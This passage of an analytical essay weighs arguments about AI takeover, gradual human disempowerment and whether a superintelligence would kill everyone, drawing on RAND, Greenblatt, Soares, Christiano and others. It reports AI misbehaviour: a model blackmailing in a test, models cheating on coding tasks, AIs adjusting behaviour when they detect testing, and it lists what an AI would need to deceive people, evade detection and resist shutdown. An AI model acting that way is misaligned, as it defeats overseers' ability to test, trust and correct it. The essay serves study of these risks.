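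People might lose influence even while they were getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. Suppose people own 95 per cent of all wealth and AIs control the other 5 per cent. If people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the AIs' by 20 per cent, after 30 years people will be more than four times as rich as before but will hold only about 26 per cent of the total. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. (Whether they would then survive is a separate question.)

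States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Automated security forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it started. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI would also have less reason to keep its citizens productive and content.

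*Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work, are the closest existing example of disempowerment without a decisive attack. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers share much of the oil money but little of the political power. They are better examples of relative disempowerment than of destitution. Norway is a counterexample because it was a democracy long before it found oil and still is. Strong institutions can therefore survive a change in the source of a state's income, although Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff it.

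Culture has depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that destroys its followers stops spreading. This has limited how harmful ideologies can become. If AIs wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney still depended on people to spread, because they shared it out of fascination.

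Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one social system to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. If AI destroyed wages, a government could tax AI and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on the state for income when it was ceasing to depend on them. Companies enriched by AI could also spend money on lobbying and advertising for further automation, much as tobacco companies once influenced laws and attitudes to smoking.

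### Whether this is the convergence claim

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a slow scenario in which AI spreads through the economy until coordinated AIs could cut humans out. It begins much like the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody needs to try to disempower people, because firms and governments are following ordinary incentives. But in the slow scenario the AIs' own goals matter, and people lose control only if the AIs use their opportunity. Some philosophers would say that people in this scenario have lost something even if the AIs never act. Bales cites Philip Pettit's view that domination requires only the ability to control others, so that a slave with a kind master is still dominated.

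The claim about gradual disempowerment differs from the convergence claim, which is about the routes open to a misaligned superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment could happen without a superintelligence, and even if AIs did what their owners wanted. Assessing it also requires different evidence, mainly about how firms, voters and governments behave under competition.

A gradual handover would still give the convergence claim important support, because it would remove human control of electricity and chips, which is an obstacle to every route to takeover. If people had already automated their power stations, chip factories and armies, a misaligned superintelligence that arrived later would have little left to take from them. This supports only the claim that it could take power, and leaves open whether it would want to.

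*The Veto Variable* describes a third way to reach a similar result. A single AI that gave weight to human welfare and had no competitors might still find it rational to leave people with formal authority but no real power. The paper treats its agreement with Kulveit's argument as evidence that we should worry more about the end state than any one route. That is reasonable advice about what to watch for, but finding two possible routes to an outcome doesn't show that the outcome is likely.

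### Remedies that worsen other risks

A society trying to avoid gradual disempowerment would face other dangers at the same time. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts them into five types in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026): catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures combine. He is optimistic overall, but he thinks the hot mess is the most likely way for things to go badly.

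In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. The shortage of computing power widens the gap between rich and poor users. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts new models to national security and AI research. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Like the First World War, the disaster has no single cause and nobody intended it. Humans make the fatal decisions, so the disaster is neither an AI takeover nor the smooth decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

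Barak's main reason for comparing the scenarios is that a remedy for one can aggravate another:

| Remedy | What it is meant to reduce | What it could worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the best models to governments and trusted companies | Misuse | Concentration of power |
| Give everyone access to strong models | Concentration of power | Misuse |
| Pause the training of new models | Loss of control | The dominance of today's leading companies, and their race for customers |
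| Keep no records of what people ask an AI | Government surveillance | Misuse that nobody detects |
| Train AIs to resist power grabs on their own initiative | Concentration of power | Human control over AI |

The last row concerns the protection people lose when AI replaces officials and soldiers. Barak agrees that AI tax inspectors wouldn't leak or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. But he doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to release secrets, because it would know too little about the wider situation and nobody would have voted for it. He would rather give legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AIs to monitor the government. This would help people discover abuses, but stopping them would still require somebody with power over the automated police to obey the courts.

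### Owners and voters

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people could lose their wages without losing their wealth. People own the companies and the machines, so by default the income from AI goes to them, and they can have AIs invest it. In the example above, human wealth would then also grow by 20 per cent a year, and people's share would stay at 95 per cent. If AIs earned money of their own, governments could tax it. The essay accepts that most people might lose out to a small class of owners, but it finds little reason to expect the owners to lose power too. Its rough guess is that, if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

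A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author pointed out in a reply that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Those rights matter more when people have no other income, because a person who lives on dividends can't earn back lost savings the way a worker can. Formal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the king has hardly any say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Kulveit and colleagues add Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

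Another reader answered that the history of monarchy is closer to a violent takeover than to a subtle drift. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those two. This history shows that people can keep a title long after losing its power, but it also suggests that the powerful usually notice and resist.

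Voters might resist too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) says humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Barak expects that if AI hurt most voters economically, a democratic government would have to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and for treating society as passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union might cushion job losses and China might restrict how companies use AI, so outcomes could differ widely between regions.

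These are good reasons to expect a struggle, but they don't show that people would win it. The machine-breakers lost, and the screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts. People whose work nobody needs can't gain leverage by striking. Voting also depends on other freedoms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as a way for people to limit what a government can do, but notes that governments can limit people in return, for example by restricting speech.

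Regional differences might not last under competition. If two countries start with equal economies, and one grows 10 per cent a year through automation while the other grows 3 per cent, the first economy will be nearly four times as large after 20 years. The more cautious country might then have to automate or accept a weak position. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

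The objection is strongest in the early stages, while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond. Barak is less sure that time helps, because governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. Gradual disempowerment looks more like climate change, which is gradual and politically contested.

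### Whether aligned AIs would protect people

If AIs reliably told the truth and pursued their users' interests, people could ask them whether they were losing control and what to do about it. The leaders of a few countries and companies would then have strong reasons to make a deal, and AI could help them negotiate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that refusing to delegate could be a mistake, because a well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people.

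It also argues that AIs probably wouldn't stay only slightly misaligned for long. Developers could have millions of them work on alignment for years during the handover. If the AIs were good enough, they would fix the remaining problems, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of AIs seeking power. Barak similarly expects misalignment to grow or shrink as AIs help to build their successors, because staying level would be a remarkable coincidence. After 20 generations, misalignment would fall to about an eighth of its original level if each generation were 10 per cent less misaligned than the last, and would grow almost sevenfold if each were 10 per cent more misaligned.

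Barak hopes to keep misalignment shrinking by having AIs monitor other AIs. He wrote in July 2026 that current models fail in ways related to their assigned task, such as cheating on it, and don't secretly pursue unrelated goals. He calls this "bounded misalignment". While it lasts, a monitor and the AI it watches are unlikely to collude, but he accepts that it may not last.

Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* ask whom a government's AIs would be aligned to. If the AIs served the state as an institution, ministers might end up approving decisions they couldn't understand or change. If they served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. Truthful AI advisers would also help only people who want truthful advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, trying to make the best case against its own view, describes a scenario in which companies sell AIs that flatter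 their customers, and customers adopt whatever beliefs make handing over control to AIs seem right. Its author found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still less worrying than AIs that seek power.

### What would make the loss permanent

Delegation disempowers people permanently only if they can never reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that to keep delegation reversible, people need a practical ability to set the important aims, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but don't need to supervise every action or understand every machine.

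A hospital that lets an AI schedule its operations can go back to human schedulers within days if some of the staff still know how to do it. Handing work to an AI is much harder to reverse if nobody remembers how to do the work, if stopping the AI would cause a disaster, or if going back requires many countries to act together. If AIs ran the whole food supply, a threat to switch them off might not be credible, because people would starve.

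These difficulties need not be permanent. People can relearn skills, build a second food supply before altering the first, and negotiate treaties. Jedlička uses the term *lock-in* for choices that become hard to reverse because so much else comes to depend on them, such as the railway gauge that Parliament chose for Britain in 1846. Britain still uses that gauge, but a later Parliament could replace it if it were willing to pay.

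The loss would be much closer to permanent if something actively prevented people from regaining control. AI-run police and armies could do this without human cooperation, whether they served their own goals or an institution that people no longer controlled. Past tyrannies relied on people, who grew old, quarrelled and sometimes disobeyed, but an automated one might have none of these weaknesses. A change in what people wanted could have a similar effect, if each generation grew up learning that human control was dangerous or pointless. This would be less secure than force, because a later generation might change its mind and take back control if it still had the means.

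Governments could test whether they can still take back work they have delegated to AI. They might run a ministry or part of a power grid without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. As dependence on AI grew, the test would become more important but also more expensive, so governments competing with one another would be more tempted to drop it.

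## Whether a successful takeover would kill everyone

Permanent AI control of the world would confirm the convergence claim even if everyone survived. For everyone to die, as Yudkowsky and Soares's title predicts, an AI would also need the ability to kill everyone, and either a reason to do so or too little reason to avoid it. Farmers, for example, have the ability to kill all their animals on any night, but they don't because they want most of them alive.

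### Whether an AI could do it

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans, across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time. ÓhÉigeartaigh nevertheless thinks some potential catastrophes are too large for people to avoid or defend against at present.

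*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors, and they did not consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

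RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the possibilities they considered: a government might give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control. But even if somebody launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would survive. Vermeer, one of the researchers, says the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

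Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Fewer than 5,000 survivors would mean less than one person in 1.6 million. The team could not say whether an AI-designed pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the disease. The AI would have to find and kill them separately while the workers who kept it running were also dying.

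Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could leave the Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat", though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. The AI would have to organise manufacturing on a huge scale and hide the purpose from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

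An AI might also combine methods, and survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. Even so, the team concluded that extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless somebody was trying to cause it. They identified four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
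- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Meeting all four would be immensely challenging, but he thinks people could plausibly build an AI that did, perhaps unintentionally. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that today's AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could make humanity lose control.

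### An AI that already has control

The RAND study examines an AI that tries to exterminate people while they still run the world. Critics who work on existential risk reply that the takeover would come first, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI could likewise take control by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. It could then kill people by any method and at any pace, since it might have billions of years.

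This is a strong reply, because most of the obstacles RAND found come from people noticing a threat and reacting to it. An AI that already controlled the world's police, factories and communications would not need secrecy, and could take its time killing the people in the last isolated villages. If it could also maintain itself, it would meet every condition on RAND's list except having the objective of killing everyone.

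The Dutch example also shows how much the objective matters, because the occupiers' aims determined whom they killed. Control of the country allowed the Germans and their collaborators to murder about three quarters of its Jews, while most other Dutch people survived the war.

The critics also object that an AI more capable than RAND's researchers need not limit itself to the three methods those researchers thought of. The argument that the AI would have unlimited time is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on a better method existing.

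RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate is also harder to apply after a takeover. It holds for RAND's three scenarios, in which people would see an accidental catastrophe developing and try to stop it. Once people could no longer stop it, an AI might kill them as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

### Death as a by-product

Yudkowsky once wrote of a future AI that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares sets out the reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which deals only with an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and to other sentient life. He gives three reasons why such an AI would kill people:

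1. Living things contain energy. The Sun has vastly more, but the AI doesn't have to choose between them. It would burn the forests as well, as long as it got more energy out of them than it spent on collecting it.
2. If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture all its light, the Earth would freeze.
3. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them than to watch them forever.

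The third reason is the weakest if the AI has secure control. One reader of Soares's post replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person with few extra resources, since it would have the same machines everywhere else anyway.

Soares says people have not killed all the cows because nobody can yet take a cow apart and reassemble the pieces into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of those that remain are alive because people like horses. An AI might likewise turn human bodies into better workers than humans. The patient ruler in Thompson's economic model spares people because it wants what they produce, so it would then lose its reason to spare them.

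Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in a reply to Soares's post that rapid industrial growth would probably make the Earth uninhabitable before anyone enclosed the Sun. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If industry on Earth doubled its energy use every year, within 13 years it would release more heat than the planet absorbs from the Sun, and the climate would become lethal well before that.

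### What sparing people would cost

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably through industrial expansion. But he argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that even a tiny motive to keep people alive could prevent this, because doing so would take so few of the AI's resources.

Keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying its spread through space. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would send probes to other galaxies, and because the universe is expanding, more galaxies move out of reach the longer it waits. But this happens over billions of years, so a short delay loses very little. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth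 of the resources the AIs could eventually use.

An AI could keep people alive without keeping the planet habitable. In the discussion below his notes, Greenblatt describes an AI that expands at full speed until it can build shelters, then pauses to move people into them before continuing. Leaving the Earth intact and building in space instead might take up to three years longer, though probably less than one, and he thinks the AI would probably also give up less than a billionth of its resources this way. Scanning people's brains and running them as software (uploading) might mean giving up only a trillionth.

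Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and a billionth is about $100,000. He observes that human societies willingly spend more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of goals, including preserving the environment and treating fictional characters well. If AIs had even one such preference in favour of living humans, it could outweigh everything they stood to gain by killing humans.

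### Where slight concern might come from

Greenblatt gives two reasons why an AI that had taken over might still want people to live. The first is that it might pick up some concern for them in training. An AI trained on human writing and feedback might acquire a mixture of values, as people do, including a reluctance to kill beings that want to live. This concern could be far too weak to stop the AI from taking power but still strong enough to make it build shelters to keep people alive.

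The other reason an AI might spare humans is that someone else might reward it for doing so. If the AI expected to meet aliens who cared about species like ours, it could keep humans alive to trade with them. Greenblatt also considers *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each has worked out that the other is reasoning in the same way. Civilisations that had kept control of their own AIs might offer such a bargain to AIs that had taken over. Greenblatt tentatively attributes about 60 per cent of his hope for human survival to trade and about 40 per cent to the AI's own concern for humans.

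Slight concern might still fail to save people in three kinds of case:

- **Impatience.** The AI might care so much about the near future that a month's delay cost it far more than a billionth of what it valued. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would gain less from a takeover and be more willing to accept a deal with humans instead.
- **Races between AIs.** Suppose two AIs each double their factories every week. If one pauses for four weeks to protect people, it ends up with a sixteenth of its rival's factories and may lose everything.
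- **Neglect.** The AI might care slightly and never get round to acting on it. People and organisations almost never do well at tiny, cheap priorities unconnected with the rest of their work, though an AI rebuilding a whole planet might manage better.

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If he is right, rivalry between AIs might protect people while the AIs still needed them, but would become the main threat to people afterwards. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doubts there would be a long fight over resources.

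### Adding up Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but he gives enough figures to show how he gets from slight concern to a forecast. All the figures are conditional on a takeover having happened.

He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If they did, he puts the chance that it would not be enough, for one of the reasons above, at 20 per cent. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent. He then allows for a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care much more than slightly, which cuts the chance that their motive is not enough from 20 per cent to about 15. After also allowing for the possibility that they do not want to expand quickly, he arrives at about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity,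 including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death | Everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want to kill people or do something equivalent | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The second row covers AIs that acquire a strange goal involving humans because humans were so prominent in their training, or that harm people to carry out a threat. The figures in the last row apply only if expansion has not already killed everyone.

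Adding the first column gives 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which more than one of the causes would kill everyone. If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22 per cent. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected death toll is therefore

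0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive at the time.

Greenblatt counts some outcomes as death even though a body or mind survives. If AIs rewired everyone's brains to approve of them, or uploaded people who would still object after thinking it over, he would call those people dead. He would not count people who agreed to be uploaded as dead, even if no living human bodies remained. His 25 per cent is therefore not quite the probability of biological extinction. He also requires the takeover to cause everyone's death within 300 years, so if AIs kept humans alive for 400 years and then killed them, he would count humanity as having survived.

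He became more pessimistic during the discussion of his notes. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35 per cent, and gave about 25 per cent for something "effectively like extinction", partly because he had become less sure what should count. He also put the chance that AIs would care enough to give up a ten-billionth of their resources at about 35 per cent. So most of his optimism now depends on trade with beings that may not exist and whose values and bargaining habits nobody knows.

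### Whether a small concern buys a small share

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, and keep caring as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. He accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something *like* humans, but he expects it to satisfy that interest by building an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and they might be very pleased with the result even if few of the original animals remained.

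A reader of Greenblatt's notes raises a different objection, that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of your resources. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is roughly a galaxy, with a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for other things.

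Another reader imagines an AI that minds killing one person as much as losing a thousandth of a star. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so the AI would not do it to gain our solar system. But if sparing people meant losing one galaxy, it would kill them all. It would spare them only if it valued each human life at more than 12 stars.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small fraction of what it has, even if that fraction is large in absolute terms. He thinks this is common in people. Even someone who tries to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or exterminate aliens when sparing them would mean giving up so little. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not have this reluctance, but Greenblatt suspects that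 many minds would also care about what they did to those already living there.

His critics think he is generalising from one species. Human reluctance to kill evolved among creatures who had to live with one another, and a system trained to complete tasks might not develop it. They also point out that if tiny preferences decide the matter, tiny harmful ones count too. An AI might slightly prefer a more beautiful or more law-abiding Earth, and that might leave no place for people. Greenblatt includes such motives in the second row of the table, and thinks an AI could usually satisfy them and still keep people alive somewhere else.

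Neither side can test its view on a superintelligence, but the claim that everyone would almost certainly die is the stronger one. It requires near-certainty that no AI in control would care enough about people to spare them, and that nobody would offer it anything in return for sparing them. A reader who found Greenblatt much too hopeful still put the chance of such concern, from all sources together, at up to 10 or 15 per cent. Greenblatt's arguments therefore work better against near-certainty than as support for his own figure of 25 per cent. Their strongest part is the calculation of the resources an AI would give up by sparing people, though this would not help people if the AI were truly indifferent to them.

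### Killing to win

An AI might also kill people because its control was not yet secure. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most of humanity or almost nobody, depending mainly on how strong the AI was. A weak AI might be unable to take or keep control while billions of potential opponents were alive. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill more people. A tiny amount of concern for people would not protect them in this situation, because sparing them might make the AI lose rather than just delay it by a month.

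Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill only a small share of the population. Several readers found this unconvincing. The plotters in a coup want a country to govern, and they have to worry about sanctions and about soldiers who refuse to shoot. An AI with enough robots would have none of these reasons for restraint, and killing everyone would prevent people from building a rival AI or launching missiles.

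Greenblatt answers that mass killing could be bad strategy. It would provoke the strongest possible response, whereas a patient AI could build its power without any fighting. He points out that the AI in the AI 2027 scenario kills people only at the end, when doing so hardly affects its prospects, and that an earlier massacre would have put its plan at risk. He also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30 per cent, since killing 30 per cent might already end organised resistance.

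Whether a successful takeover would kill everyone depends on how the AI takes power. An AI that had to act early because it feared a rival would have much more military reason to kill people than one that won through a long, voluntary handover, which would have little.

### All or almost none

Greenblatt's figures leave room for many futures in which a large minority of people die and the rest live on. Another estimate, written in response to his, has much less room for them:

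- a 29 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, or keeps a tiny fraction of humanity alive in something like a zoo
- an 8 per cent chance that it kills more than 1 per cent of people but fewer than 99 per cent
- a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent

Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these do not assume a takeover. The argument behind them is that outcomes between few deaths and extinction are unstable. If factories were boiling the oceans, people would fight, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals can keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of staff and beds, and an army can protect civilians until it collapses. Air accidents show a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

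Many disasters in history killed a large share of a population without wiping it out. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. The peoples of the Americas lost most of their numbers after 1492, but their descendants still live there. However, an AI with total control could search everywhere for survivors, which neither the plague nor the conquistadors could do. These precedents therefore weaken the case that everyone would die during a takeover more than the case that everyone would die after it.

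The same estimate also allows for a rogue AI that behaves less rationally than Greenblatt's estimate assumes. Current models that defy people often seem to have slipped into a confused or malicious persona rather than calculated what defiance would gain them. A superintelligence that went wrong in the same way might kill everyone even if doing so severely harmed its own interests, in which case it would not matter how little it would give up by sparing people. It is unclear whether such an unstable system could carry out a takeover that required years of patience.

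According to this estimate, about 89 per cent of people would die in a takeover, compared with 50 per cent in Greenblatt's. That figure seems to come from treating the first two outcomes as takeovers and assuming that the second kills half of humanity, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89 per cent. If so, it leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If 10 of the 63 percentage points in the third group were such takeovers, the expected toll from a takeover would fall to about 33 / 47, or 70 per cent. Part of the gap between the two forecasts may therefore come from different definitions of a takeover.

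Greenblatt's definition also excludes cases in which AIs gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the bargain. His 25 per cent figure therefore does not cover many of the gradual handovers in which people give up control without a fight.

### Alive but not in control

None of these forecasts includes people regaining power after a completed takeover. Greenblatt says that survivors would be disempowered, and that the future would probably be much worse than one shaped by humans. The people in his shelters would live because an AI had decided that saving them was worth a month's delay, and they could do nothing if it changed its mind. The same is true of the people in the zoo, and of anyone an AI preserved as software to sell to aliens.

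Several participants think the argument about extinction matters less than it seems. Christiano considers the probability of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Soares cares most about whether the universe has a wonderful future, and says he can't confidently rule out humanity getting a small one on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or in an alien zoo.

Another reader of Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If extinction is only one of several likely results of a takeover, the reader argued, telling the public that everyone will almost certainly die would mislead them about what they care about most. The reader compared this to climate activists saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill the whole human race. Soares answered that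 his post covers only AIs that are indifferent to people, and that he does expect death, because he would describe every plausible future he can see after a takeover that way.

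## What evidence bears on the claim, and how confident people are

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so every forecast of what one would do rests on argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence and that their theory makes no testable predictions. The three critics have a stake in the matter. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to use AI to automate as much work as possible, and they were replying to people who say the critics' work will destroy the world.

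### Parables and predictions

Barnett and colleagues complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth and over 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. They want a theory of training that also predicts something about weaker AIs, so that people can find out if it is wrong. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

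The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists misbehaviour by real AI systems. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what you would expect if AIs had alien drives that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are thoroughly human behaviours, and that they are rare in AIs.

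They have a point about the word "alien", but the premise that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals requires only goals that its developers didn't intend, and no developer wanted any of this behaviour. Whether an AI's drives are human or alien matters more for what it would do after a takeover. An AI with human-like drives might be more reluctant to kill everyone, though it could still want power, as plenty of humans have.

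Barnett and colleagues also compare a friendly AI to a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have eaten many coworkers' cookies and know that poisoning is rare. No AI has yet had a real chance to take over the world, so there is no similar record for AI.

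They make a stronger argument when they say that the theory "only ever explains data after the fact". Suppose you are 60 per cent confident that AIs are misaligned, and you think there is an even chance that tests will catch one blackmailing somebody. If catching one would raise your confidence to 70 per cent, catching none must lower it to 50, because the two results have to average out to the confidence you started with. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't count blackmail as evidence for their theory without counting years of friendly service as evidence against it.

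Yudkowsky and Soares can say that friendly service is weak evidence of loyalty. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of being loyal, a 25 per cent chance of being a careless schemer and a 25 per cent chance of being a patient one. The chance that a year passes without anyone catching it plotting is 100 per cent if it is loyal, 10 per cent if it is a careless schemer and 90 per cent if it is a patient one. After such a year, the chance that it is loyal rises to 67 per cent and the chance that it is a careless schemer falls to 3 per cent, but the chance that it is a patient schemer rises from 25 to 30 per cent. Millions of uneventful conversations are therefore reassuring overall, but they are least useful for ruling out patient schemers, the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

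### Testing the premises one at a time

Yudkowsky and Soares don't propose a decisive test of whether an AI could take over, because that would mean letting one try. If it succeeded, nobody would be able to use the result.

This makes the claim hard to check in time, though it could still be falsified. If somebody built a superintelligence with methods like today's and people were still in charge 50 years later, the book's thesis would look badly wrong. Forecasts about nuclear war have a similar problem, but researchers can study parts of them separately, such as how cities burn and how far smoke spreads. The five premises of the convergence claim can also be studied separately.

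| Premise | What people can check beforehand | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like the present ones | Whether AI abilities keep growing, and at which tasks | Whether the growth continues far beyond human level |
| 2. Its goals are not the intended ones | Whether training gives weaker AIs the intended goals, and whether they keep them in new situations | Whether a much more capable successor would keep them |
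| 3. Taking power would serve those goals | Whether AIs resist shutdown, get round restrictions or gather more resources than a task needs | What an AI does when it is sure of winning |
| 4. It finds a working route to power | How good AIs are at hacking, persuasion and laboratory work, and how good the defences are | A contest that combines all of these against people who fight back |
| 5. The result is permanent | Whether people can take back work they have handed to AI | Whether they could take it back from an AI that resisted |

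Barnett and colleagues, like Collier, expect people to learn a great deal from AIs at intermediate levels of power. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Defenders of the book should count that as real evidence about premise 2, but it has little bearing on premise 3.

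The tests may also be getting less reliable. In a November 2026 lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Paul Christiano said that AIs can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants. He also expects that an AI resisting a shutdown could spread confusion about whether the AI, a government or a technology company was to blame. Even a failed takeover attempt might therefore leave people arguing about what had happened.

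### A famous proof and no takeover

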